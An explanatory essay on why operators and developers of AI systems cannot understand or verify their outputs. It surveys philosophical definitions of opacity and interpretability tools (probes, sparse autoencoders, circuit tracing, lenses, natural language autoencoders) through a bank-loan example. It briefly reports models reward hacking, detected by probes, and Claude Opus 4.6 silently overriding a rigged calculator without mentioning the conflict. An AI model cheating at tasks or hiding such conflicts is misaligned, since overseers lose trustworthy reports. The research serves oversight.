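# Why the people who run a powerful AI system may be unable to understand it or verify its effects

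## What does it mean for an AI system to be opaque to the people who run it?

An AI system is opaque to someone who cannot know what they would need to know to explain or justify its outputs. The same system can be opaque to one person and much less so to another. The people who run a powerful AI system can often see little more than what they put into it and what comes out. They act on answers that look competent without being able to say how the system arrived at them. Once the system has given thousands of such answers, they cannot say what effects those answers have had either.

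Suppose a loan officer gives a bank's AI system an applicant's file, which contains bank statements, proof of income and a letter about the shop the applicant wants to open. The system returns "refuse" with a few fluent sentences of reasons, and the officer refuses the loan. Nobody at the bank can follow the computation that produced this answer, and they will never find out how the shop would have done.

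### What is inside, and who can see it

The core of such a system is a model, a trained neural network. Programmers write the rules of ordinary software line by line, whereas the developers of a neural network write a learning procedure that produces the rules. *Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) describes a network as having an input layer, an output layer and one or more "hidden" layers between them. Each unit takes numbers from other units, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes a number on.

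Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* starts from the perceptron, a simple 1958 design that outputs one if the weighted sum of its inputs is over a threshold and zero otherwise. Suppose a perceptron for loans has three yes-or-no inputs: a steady job (weight 2), a missed payment in the past year (weight −3) and home ownership (weight 2). The threshold is zero. An applicant with a steady job, a missed payment and no home gets 2 − 3 = −1, and the output is "refuse". An applicant who also owns a home gets 2 − 3 + 2 = 1, and the output is "lend". The weights are the same for every applicant. The intermediate numbers the network computes for a particular applicant, such as −1 or 1, are its activations.

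Training sets the network's weights. In its simplest form, it compares the network's output for an example with the output the developer wanted, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Müller distinguishes this from training in which the network gets only a broad target, such as winning a game, and from training without feedback, which looks for patterns. A large language model, the kind behind a chatbot, first learns to predict text and then, in later rounds, to produce answers that score well by the developer's criteria. No one chose any of its billions of weights by hand.

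How much of this a person can see depends on their role. The developer, the organisation that trained the model, holds the weights and the training data and can record the activations for any input. The operator, here the bank, runs the system and acts on its outputs. If the bank rents the model over the internet, it sees only inputs and outputs. If the developer has published the weights and the bank runs its own copy, the bank can also inspect the weights and activations, though perhaps not the training data. The loan officer, as a user, sees only what appears on a screen, and the applicant sees only a letter. An auditor, who examines the system to vouch for it or report its faults, sees what the developer or the bank agrees to show.

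Lack of access is only part of why a system is opaque, though. A bank with every weight on its own disk has a very long list of numbers, and even the developer cannot tell just by reading them why the model refused the shopkeeper.

### Understanding and verification

The bank may not understand how the system gets from a file to a recommendation. It may also lack verification that an output is correct or that an effect is the intended one. The bank can have either understanding or verification without the other.

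Suppose the officer asks the system whether the applicant's statements contain a missed payment, and the system points to a line in March. She checks the line and finds the missed payment, so she has verified the answer without knowing how the model found it. Now suppose the bank goes back to a paper scorecard that gives points for income and for years in the same job. Everyone at the bank can understand how the scorecard works and see exactly why an applicant scored 41 when the pass mark was 45. But they can't verify that 45 was the right pass mark for that person, because the bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid their loans.

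Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, makes a similar distinction for scientists who use machine learning. Their control over a method has two conditions. "Tracking" requires that the method can be shown to be responsive to the standards of their field, and "tracing" requires that someone can tell how the result came about. Both conditions, and control itself, are matters of degree.

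Some philosophers hold that verification is enough. Their view, computational reliabilism, is that a person is justified in believing a computer system's output if the system is reliable, whether or not anyone can follow its workings. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, defend a position of this kind for astronomy, but they argue that astronomers should trust an opaque learned method only where other methods provide independent checks on its results. The bank has hardly any such checks on its refusals. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, adds that reliability can depend on which group is measured. A diagnostic system may do better than doctors across the whole population but worse among patients with one particular disease, or the reverse, with no obvious reason to prefer either comparison. A lending model could likewise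 do better than the bank's officers across the country and worse for shopkeepers in one town.

### Wiener and Weizenbaum

The concern that machines could be opaque to the people who build and run them predates modern AI. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) discussed a checkers program that adjusted the weighting of its strategy based on its past games. After ten to twenty hours of this, it could beat the man who had programmed it. Wiener granted that people can eventually understand any machine they build, but warned that they might do so only long after it had finished its task, when criticism would be of no use. He wrote that such programming tends to "remove from the mind of the designer and operator an effective understanding" of many of the stages by which the machine reaches its conclusions.

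Wiener thought an off switch was not enough, because the person in charge of a fast machine may have full power to stop it and no information about when to do so. He compared this person to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who has sound muscles but cannot stand up because he cannot sense his body's position. In another of his examples, a bottle factory is programmed for maximum output, and its owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The owner may understand how the factory works and still learn of its effects too late.

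Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, cited Wiener's article but focused on how people put programs together rather than on speed. In *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, Weizenbaum (1972) began with programs that rest on a theory, such as Mathlab, which did applied mathematics. Program errors aside, a user who thinks a Mathlab result is wrong is disputing a specific piece of mathematics, and can look it up. Governments and armed forces also relied on programs with no underlying theory, which Weizenbaum described as "enormous patchworks of programming techniques strung together to make them work". He had in mind the target selection systems of the Vietnam war and the Pentagon's war games, whose users had no theory to consult if they doubted the output.

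Weizenbaum devoted a chapter of his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* to such programs. In the preface, which the magazine Computers and People reprinted in 1976, he argued that computers ought not to do certain tasks, whether or not they can. *What computers shouldn't do*, a university lecture slide on his argument, connects that conclusion to incomprehensibility. It uses the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, since one may know how the machine works without knowing why it made a particular move. People had at least written every piece of Weizenbaum's patchwork programs, whereas nobody wrote the rule that led a trained model to turn the shopkeeper away.

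### Definitions of opacity

Most later writers start from a definition that Humphreys (2009) gave for computer simulations in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. A process is epistemically opaque to an agent X at time t if and only if X does not know some epistemically relevant element of it at t. It is *essentially* epistemically opaque to X if X's own nature makes it impossible for X to know all those elements. X may be able to overcome the first kind of opacity by learning the missing elements, for example from a manual, but not the second.

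Humphreys lets what counts as "epistemically relevant" vary with the kind of process. In his example, one reader of a mathematical proof needs a certain step as part of the justification, while another finds it too trivial to count. At the bank, the officer may need to know only which facts in the file counted against the applicant, while an engineer looking for a fault may need to know far more. A person could therefore remove the opacity that matters for one purpose without removing the rest.

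Humphreys thought most processes in computational science were essentially opaque to human beings, individually or in groups, because the computations are too fast and too complex for anyone to reproduce or understand in practice. Creel disagrees about speed, because even the simplest sum on a modern computer is too fast to watch, and a programmer can read the log afterwards. The opacity comes from size and complexity, because a person might understand each line of a long computation but need more than a lifetime to get through them all. Even essential opacity belongs to a particular process. Humphreys accepted that if mathematicians found an exact solution to the equations behind a simulation, the opacity between model and application would disappear, since nobody would need the long computation any more.

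A useful test of opacity seems to be whether the relevant experts can trace a failure back to its cause. A reader suggested this in the comments under Schliesser's (2026) essay, *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, after another reader asked whether the term also covered his refrigerator, his phone and the pasteurisation of milk, none of which he understood. The test answers the objection that nearly everything is opaque to nearly everyone, since experts can generally find out why a refrigerator failed or a batch of milk spoiled. Schliesser worries that with large language models they often cannot be confident they have found the cause, and that an institution then learns less from its own disasters.

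Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper *How the machine 'thinks'* identifies three sources of opacity, which Doboszewski and Elder list as corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and the scale and complexity of the systems. Burrell, as quoted by Creel, describes the third as a mismatch between mathematical optimisation in very many dimensions and "the demands of human-scale reasoning and styles of semantic interpretation". All three affect the bank. The developer keeps its weights and training data secret, though a court or a regulator could force it to disclose them. The officer could not understand the weights even if she had them, though a course in machine learning would help her a little. Even the developer's best engineer, with access to every file, would still face the mismatch, because the model's computation does not come in the form of reasons about shops and repayments.

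Creel leaves secrecy and lack of skill aside and takes apart what remains, the opacity that troubles people who have both the access and the training. Her analysis separates three things such a person might know:

- Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rule by which the system turns an input into an output. For the bank, that is the rule that in effect sorts applicants.
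- Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code realises that algorithm, which for a network would mean how its units and weights together carry out the sorting.
- Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, on particular hardware and particular data. If the shopkeeper's file had picked up a stranger's default through a mix-up of addresses, only someone who examined that run would find it.

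Having one of these does not guarantee having the others. For example, an engineer who has a neural network's weights and input can, at least in a smaller network, trace every unit's response and predict the output correctly, but still not know why the network classified the input as it did or how much each unit contributed. A machine learning system also contains two algorithms, one that guides the learning and one that the learning produces. Developers know the learning algorithm well because they wrote it, but the learned algorithm makes the decisions, such as who gets a loan.

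Müller classifies opacity by whom it affects and whether anyone could remedy it. Under *shallow* opacity, the applicant does not know why the bank refused her, but the bank could find out if it wanted to. When the bank tells her "the system has decided", it is exercising power. Under *standard* opacity, the experts do not know either, and research may not help them. Müller introduces *deep* opacity through privacy. An analyst can tell the applicant what a given method extracts from a given set of the bank's records, but no one can tell her what a future method might extract, or what the records might reveal when combined with another database. A few years of card payments might reveal an illness. Humphreys's essential opacity comes from the limits of the knower, but deep opacity would remain even with perfect knowledge of today's system, because the relevant methods and data may not exist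 yet.

Müller also points out that someone who asks "why?" after a refusal usually wants a reason that would make the decision fair, not just an account of what caused it. A complete list of the multiplications that led to "refuse" would give the shopkeeper only the causes, and so would leave them no better off.

### When the system changes

All these definitions treat the system as fixed, but operators regularly replace or adjust their models. Hatherley calls the resulting problem update opacity. Experts who inspect a model cannot say why, in general, the current version gives output y for an input x when the previous version gave z for the same input. Hatherley classes this as a form of inference opacity, Søgaard's term for experts' inability to say why a model goes from a given input to a given output, but update opacity also involves a comparison over time.

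His own example is a doctor who sees two patients alike in every relevant respect, one before an update and one after, and the system gives them different diagnoses. At the bank, one shopkeeper applies in May and receives a loan, but another who applies in June is refused, even though their files match in everything that matters. The newer version may not be better, since retraining on additional data can lower accuracy, either overall or for the group that was already worst served. Two branches can also disagree on the same day if each updates its own copy on local data.

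Updates also undermine what the officer has learned about the system. Over months she has developed a sense of when to trust it and when to overrule it, but after an update that sense is based on a model that is no longer running. Hatherley cites work by Bansal and colleagues, who found that updates disrupted users' mental models in this way, and that the combined accuracy of person and machine dropped steeply until the users had relearned the system. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, describe the problem instead as a failure of access. Perhaps nobody recorded the change, or the record sits in another department or is so technical that an officer with a queue of applicants cannot use it. A new cut-off score or a different data feed can also alter the answers, even if the weights stay the same. Announcing every such change would bury the few that matter, so someone has to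 choose which ones the officer hears about.

Hatherley considers the objection that this is a double standard, since human experts also change their minds and often leave their colleagues guessing. He replies that a human expert can answer questions about why she now judges the same case differently, and that a small update can change a model's behaviour far more abruptly than a little new learning changes hers. This contrast is less clear for a language model than for the diagnostic systems he has in mind. If the bank asks its system why June differs from May, the June version will give a fluent reply, but that reply may not describe what the weights computed in either month.

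## Why can the people who trained a model not simply read it?

A model's developer has full access to it and still can't say how it reached an answer. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an index of the company's research on the inner workings of language models, opens with the remark that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

Researchers usually attribute the difficulty of reading a model to its size, to the way concepts share the same parts of the network, or to the possibility that the model uses concepts people don't have. Size is a strong reason, mostly because the parts can interact in an enormous number of ways. The case that the overlapping concepts cannot be separated has weakened considerably during 2026. There is little evidence on whether models use concepts people don't have.

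### Volume

Reading one weight a second without stopping, a person would need about 31,700 years to read a model with a trillion weights. Even if 31,700 people split the work and finished in a year, they would still not know why the bank refused the shopkeeper. A reader could interpret the weight of −3 in the three-input perceptron because it belonged to an input labelled "missed payment". Nearly all the weights in a large network connect one unlabelled unit to another, so the effect of each depends on many others.

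Sampling doesn't help much for the same reason. A buyer can judge a sack of grain from a handful because one handful is much like another and the buyer only wants an average. A random sample of weights would give a good estimate of the average weight, but the rule that turned the shopkeeper away depends on how particular weights work together. If an engineer samples one weight in a thousand, she has a one-in-a-million chance of picking both members of a given pair.

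She could instead record the model's activations on a few thousand loan files. But those recordings can't show her what happens on a kind of file that isn't among them. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) says that anticipating such cases was one of the original reasons for interpretability research, since developers and users were still discovering capabilities in large models years after training.

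A summary has to leave things out, and someone has to know which things matter. Researchers can roughly measure which of a network's activations matter by setting the weakest activations of its neurons (its hidden units) to zero and checking how much worse the model gets at predicting text. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that sends each token (a word or piece of a word) through only a few of its many groups of neurons. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those groups to zero, the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9%.

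Even if most of a model could go unread, the number of neurons left to read would still tend to grow with the model's size. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% allowance to 23 open models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number rose only 1.4-fold in the Granite family, which covers a much narrower range of sizes.

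Spending one second on each of those 286,000 neurons would take more than three days for a single token, and a refusal with a few sentences of reasons might run to sixty tokens or more. The neuron count is a crude measure. It may be too high, because explaining one answer may take far fewer neurons than predicting text in general, or too low, because average loss could rise only slightly even if some rare behaviour disappeared completely.

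So a model is too large for people to read by hand. Size is less of an obstacle when machines do the reading, and Tigges and colleagues already had AI agents write the descriptions of the neurons they studied. But people who rely on those descriptions are trusting an AI system that is itself opaque.

### Entanglement

Machine help would be of little use if a model's parts had no separate meanings to describe, and for several years many interpretability researchers believed that neurons had none. Their best-known example was a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call neurons that respond to seemingly unrelated things polysemantic.

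The leading explanation was superposition, which Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic worked out in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) using networks small enough to understand completely. On this account, a network that has to track more features than it has neurons stores them as overlapping patterns across several neurons. The overlap does little harm as long as few of the features occur together.

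Suppose a network uses two neurons to represent three features of a loan file: a missed payment (A), a letter written in French (B) and a seasonal business (C). The two neurons hold two numbers, which we can plot as a point on a sheet of paper. Each feature gets an arrow of length one from the centre, and the arrows point 120 degrees apart, so A is (1, 0), B is (−0.5, 0.87) and C is (−0.5, −0.87). The network stores a file by adding the arrows for the features the file has. A later layer reads a feature by multiplying each stored number by the matching number in that feature's arrow and adding the two results.

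| Features in the file | Stored numbers | Readout for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| A only | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |
| none | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

When the file has only a missed payment, a later layer that ignores negative numbers recovers that feature exactly. When the letter is also in French, both features come out at half strength. If the business is seasonal as well, the three arrows cancel and the file looks like one with none of the features. If files that combine these features are rare, the network can represent the third feature with little added error overall.

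An engineer who inspects these neurons one at a time finds that each responds to several unrelated things. The first goes up for a missed payment and down for French or seasonal trade, and the second goes up for French and down for seasonal trade. She can't learn anything from the particular mixture, because the model would have worked just as well with all three arrows turned by the same angle. Researchers responded by training a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the mixtures, and then studied that model instead.

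In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its evidence. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and had helped find some of the original examples. He now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article.

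Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1. He could interpret almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer. After he made some ordinary improvements to the architecture, keeping the size and training data the same, he could easily interpret 99 to 100% of them. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small versions had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, where the larger versions had separate neurons for specific cars. If superposition explained the uninterpretable neurons, the small versions should have had neurons that each responded to several unrelated things.

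His main figure for language models comes from Qwen3-32B, another open model. He and his colleagues looked separately at each neuron's positive and negative activations, which they call its poles. Roughly 90% of the poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and the team did not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%. They found similar results in models with trillions of weights, such as Kimi K3. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable on its most generous measure, though with weaker tools.

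Cammarata thinks most of the remaining mixtures come from how neurons grow during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think the things it detects are unrelated.

The 90% is a rough figure. Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and says the result depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what one regards as a single thing. His neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and the person counting has to decide whether those are one thing or three.

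Neat descriptions call for caution more generally. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) cites reports that several standard methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have not learned anything. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard brain-scan analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon.

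Tigges and colleagues required more of a neuron's description than plausibility. In a fairly easy test, another model used the description to distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text, with 95% accuracy. In a harder test, the model used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. The simulation repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by switching the neuron off. They still concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

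Researchers at Anthropic reached a similar view with a different method. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a neuron contributes to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. They tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on a prompt about password cracking and on another about the Gospels. In both cases it adds the name "John", for the program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, but the two prompts seem unrelated if one looks only at what makes the neuron fire.

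In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less, and its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making the model get a fact wrong still usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. Earlier in the year, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had found that neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as the features of sparse autoencoders, which suggests that a compact description does not require a sparse autoencoder.

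A model could still have superposition even if each of its neurons fired on only one concept. The LessWrong forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes superposition from neurons firing on unrelated concepts. The two numbers in the loan example could be neurons, but they could also be entries in the list of numbers that a model's layers use to pass results to one another. That list has far fewer entries than the model has neurons, so even if every neuron adds one clear concept to it, the concepts have to overlap there.

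Entanglement therefore still seems to be an obstacle, but a much smaller one than it appeared in 2022. Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models. Outsiders can't check whether it applies to the leading developers' closed models, though testingthewaters expects that at least some of it does.

### From the parts to the whole

Suppose these findings are right, and the bank has an accurate label for every neuron that fired on the shopkeeper's file. The labels might include "small food businesses", "overdraft fees", "March" and "formal letters". The officer would know what the model had detected in the file, but not how tens of thousands of such signals combined into "refuse", or whether the model would still have refused without the overdraft fees.

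The main difficulty is the number of possible combinations. Among 286,000 neurons there are about 41 billion pairs, and an effect can depend on more than two neurons at once. Most of these pairs probably don't matter, but labels for individual neurons don't show which ones do. They also leave out attention, the part of a language model that moves information from one word to another.

*the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, disputes the assumption that a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe a model. Cammarata himself accepts that it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

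His critics went further in reactions that Newsroom America collected. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch that made the underlying problems no easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a top model works. Hilton's figure may not contradict Cammarata's 90%, because one could label nearly every neuron and still explain only a tiny part of what they compute together. There is no agreed way to measure how much of that joint computation people understand, so 0.01% is best read as a strong opinion.

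Labels are still useful when nobody understands the whole model. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons chosen for what makes them fire and what they contribute detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had gone through further training. The bank might likewise be able to check whether neurons for an applicant's religion were active when the system refused a loan, which would be useful even if nobody could explain the rest of the refusal.

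### Concepts that people do not have

A model may also have learned something that people cannot label because they have no word for it. *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* allows that a model could consist of cleanly separate units, many of which do not match any concept that people find easy to interpret. Such units are hard to tell apart from entangled ones. For example, the cat-and-car neuron looked like an arbitrary mixture to someone who had never thought of the V shape.

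The best evidence on whether people can learn a machine's concepts comes from chess. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system, learned the game by playing against itself, without human games to imitate. Lisa Schut, Been Kim and colleagues searched its activations for patterns that represented chess concepts. They kept the concepts that another network could learn from examples and that did not appear in human games. Then they tried to teach these concepts to four grandmasters, who first solved puzzles unaided, then studied puzzles along with AlphaZero's moves, and finally solved new ones.

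The grandmasters got better at the puzzles, learning from board positions rather than verbal explanations. Kim had borrowed the "zone of proximal development", the range of things a learner can manage with some help, from research on teaching. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), the players' commentary suggested that they had explicitly understood some of the ideas behind the moves, but it is hard to say how completely.

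The study shows that people can learn at least some machine concepts. It can't show that they can learn most of them, because the researchers had already dropped the concepts that another network failed to learn. The study also tested only four players, and some of their improvement may have come from practice with this kind of puzzle. Chess is a favourable case, too, because the players had studied it for most of their lives and could compare their moves with AlphaZero's strong ones. The loan officer has no comparable way to check her decisions about the applicants she refuses.

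It is unclear how much unfamiliar concepts contribute to making language models hard to understand. These models learn mostly from text that people wrote, so many of their concepts should be familiar, and the neuron labels of 2026 are consistent with this. Unfamiliar concepts are probably a bigger problem in networks that learn from physical measurements or from playing against themselves.

### A permanent limit or unfinished science?

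The clearest reason to think the opacity is permanent is Humphreys's idea of essential opacity, which attributes it to the nature of the human mind, something better tools do not change. The volume argument supports him, because a large model takes more steps to produce even one word than anyone will ever follow.

Mario Krenn, a University of Tübingen researcher who works on AI for physics, expects that computers will probably soon produce solutions in physics that physicists can no longer understand, according to Newsroom America. He calls this the "dystopia of future science" and considers it unacceptable, because the goal of physics is to understand everything from first principles. But he doesn't think it is inevitable, and he argues that new tools, which might themselves use AI, could break such solutions into pieces that people can manage.

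In an essay on interpretability, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the opacity as a scientific problem that people can solve. He called our lack of understanding of AI "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology" and said that people outside the field were right to be alarmed. He said the aim was something like a highly precise MRI that would fully reveal a model's inner workings. Several recent breakthroughs had convinced him that the field was on the right track and had a real chance of success.

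Cammarata is optimistic because, if neurons are already the natural units, researchers can study networks directly, form explanations and have many AI agents test them, much as in other experimental sciences. He calls his retrained InceptionV1 the first non-trivial network that "I feel I mostly understand". This is probably the best evidence for his side, since the original network had seemed almost unreadable. But InceptionV1 is a small image classifier, and nobody has done the same for a large language model.

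The two sides partly mean different things by "understanding". Humphreys is right if understanding means following the whole computation, but Amodei and Cammarata could still be right if it means having a much shorter account that correctly answers the questions people care about. Humphreys makes an exception for simulations whose equations turn out to have an exact solution, which leaves room for such an account.

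The answer seems to depend on whether such a short account exists for a large model. Cammarata's finding that a general car neuron gives way to many specific ones as a network grows is encouraging, because a summary could group the specific neurons together again. The rising number of neurons per token in inneratom-ai's study is some evidence against a short account, but many of those neurons might fit under a few headings. Meloux and colleagues raise the further problem that more than one explanation may fit the recorded computation equally well. Researchers would then need new experiments to choose between them, because more of the same data wouldn't help.

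Someone can expect interpretability research to succeed and still doubt that it will succeed in time. Amodei wrote that AI as a whole was further ahead than interpretability and was advancing very quickly. Developers could therefore keep releasing models that nobody yet understands, even if enough research would eventually explain each one.

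## How much can today's tools reveal about what happens inside a model?

Researchers can often find out what information a model's activations contain, and sometimes how that information led to a particular answer. They can't yet give a complete account of how a large model produces even one word. With some tools, researchers test a narrow question they chose beforehand. With others, they can discover things they didn't know to look for, but the results are harder to check.

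All of these tools need the model's activations, so a bank that only rents its model can't use any of them.

### What a layer contains

A linear probe tests whether a model's activations contain a particular piece of information. Suppose an engineer at the bank wants to know whether the model registers missed payments. She labels a few thousand loan files by hand, runs them through the model and records the activations at one layer. She trains the probe, in effect a perceptron that outputs "yes" if a weighted sum of the activations is above a threshold. If the probe also classifies new files correctly, that layer contains the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

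The two-neuron network stored a missed payment as (1, 0), a French letter as (−0.5, 0.87) and a seasonal business as (−0.5, −0.87). A probe for missed payments could give the first number a weight of 1, ignore the second and use a threshold of 0.25. A file with only a missed payment scores 1, and one that also has a French letter scores 0.5, so the probe detects the missed payment in both. A file with only a French letter scores −0.5, which is below the threshold. The probe is wrong only about a file with all three features, which cancel out and give a score of 0.

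Probes need so little computation that a developer can run them on everything a model produces. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes a clear signal in models' activations when they reward hack, that is, earn a high score by cheating at a task. The company built probes that detect this signal as the model works.

But a probe can only find what someone has thought to look for, and finding it doesn't show that the model uses it. The bank's model might carry an applicant's postcode through every layer just because the postcode was in the file. To find out whether the postcode affects decisions, the engineer has to change the activations that represent it and see whether the decisions change. One way to do this, called steering, is to add a chosen set of numbers to the activations while the model runs.

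Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder without first deciding what to look for. It is a second, smaller network that takes in the activations at one layer and returns a short list of features, each with a strength. Each feature has its own pattern of activations, and the autoencoder tries to rebuild the original activations by scaling these patterns by their strengths and adding them up. It is trained to do this accurately while keeping the list short. A person or another model then reads the passages in which a feature is strongest and labels the feature.

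Suppose a sparse autoencoder has learned the three arrows from the loan example and receives the numbers (0.5, 0.87). It returns a missed payment and a French letter, each at strength 1, because those two arrows add up to (0.5, 0.87). The engineer has recovered two facts from two mixed numbers. But if the autoencoder had room for a fourth feature, it could learn a single arrow at (0.5, 0.87) that means "missed payment and French letter". It could then describe the file with one feature instead of two, so training would tend to favour the new arrow if such files were common enough, even though the network itself never used the combination as a single feature. The features an engineer finds therefore depend partly on the tool's settings.

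Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes the results as disappointing. The team reconstructed activations more accurately with a given number of features, but couldn't say what the remaining error meant for anyone's understanding of the model. They also expected probes built on these features to handle unfamiliar data better than ordinary probes, which mostly turned out to be false. Sparse autoencoders did help them notice things they hadn't been looking for, such as separate features for people and places the model knows facts about and for those it doesn't. The team concluded that someone who already has a clear question is better off collecting labelled examples.

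### How one thing leads to another

Probes and sparse autoencoders show what is in a layer, but not how it leads to the answer. To study that, researchers use circuit tracing, which produces a diagram called an attribution graph for a single prompt. They run the prompt and list the active features in each layer, using a tool similar to a sparse autoencoder. Then they calculate how much each feature raised or lowered the activity of later features and the score of the output word. They drop the weak connections, group and label the rest, and check the diagram by switching features off to see whether the output changes as predicted.

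Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and asked it to use a calculator tool they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The researchers used attribution graphs to investigate why. They found that a feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model was still processing the question, before the tool had returned anything. The final answer drew on both this early result and the tool's, but more strongly on the early one. So the model seems to have worked out the sum itself and then overridden the tool.

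Circuit tracing often doesn't give such a clear explanation. Jack Lindsey, Wes Gurnee and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) and reported that, by their own judgement, it gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even their successful graphs covered only a small part of what the model was doing. Most of the prompts were short, and the share would probably be lower for a loan file that runs to thousands of words.

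Another group of tools, called lenses, turns activations into a ranked list of words. A language model finishes its computation by multiplying its last layer's activations by a large table of weights, which gives a score for every word it could write next. The simplest lens, the logit lens, applies the same table to an earlier layer's activations, skipping the layers in between. If "refuse" ranks near the top when the lens is applied halfway through the bank's model, the activations there already point towards a refusal.

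But the layers in between change the activations, so the final table may translate the earlier ones into the wrong words. The Jacobian lens of 2026 corrects for this. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a computation changes when each of its inputs changes slightly. If raising an early activation by 0.1 lowers a final one by 0.2, the entry for that pair is −2. The logit lens would miss this reversal, but the Jacobian lens accounts for it by multiplying the early activations by the Jacobian before the final table turns them into words. The correction is approximate because a Jacobian describes the effects of small changes, and large changes may have different effects.

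Any lens outputs a list of single words, and a sparse autoencoder outputs a list of features from a fixed catalogue. Neither list can easily express something like "the applicant seems to be hiding a second loan".

### Turning activations into text

A natural language autoencoder, a method that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, describes activations in ordinary sentences. It consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives the activations at one layer for one token, inserted into its prompt where a word would normally go, and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads only this description and tries to reproduce the original activations.

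Training aims to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible. The error is ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖², the sum of the squared differences between the original numbers, *h*, and the reconstructed numbers, *ĥ*. The training procedure can correct the reconstructor directly because the original numbers are known. Since there is no known correct description to train the verbalizer on, it writes several descriptions of the same activations, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to write descriptions like the ones that led to a small error.

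The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained (FVE), where *h̄* is the average of the activations over many passages:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

The bottom of the fraction is the error from ignoring the description and always guessing the average. An FVE of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than that guess, and an FVE of 1 means it is perfect. Suppose the activations are (1, 0), the average is (0, 0) and the reconstructor produces (0.6, 0.2). Its error is 0.4² + 0.2² = 0.2, while the error from guessing the average is 1. If both errors were this size throughout, the FVE would be 0.8.

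At first the verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never seen activations in place of a word. The researchers therefore began by training both models on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the passages that produced the activations. This brought the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4, and reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on sixteen high-end chips and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71.

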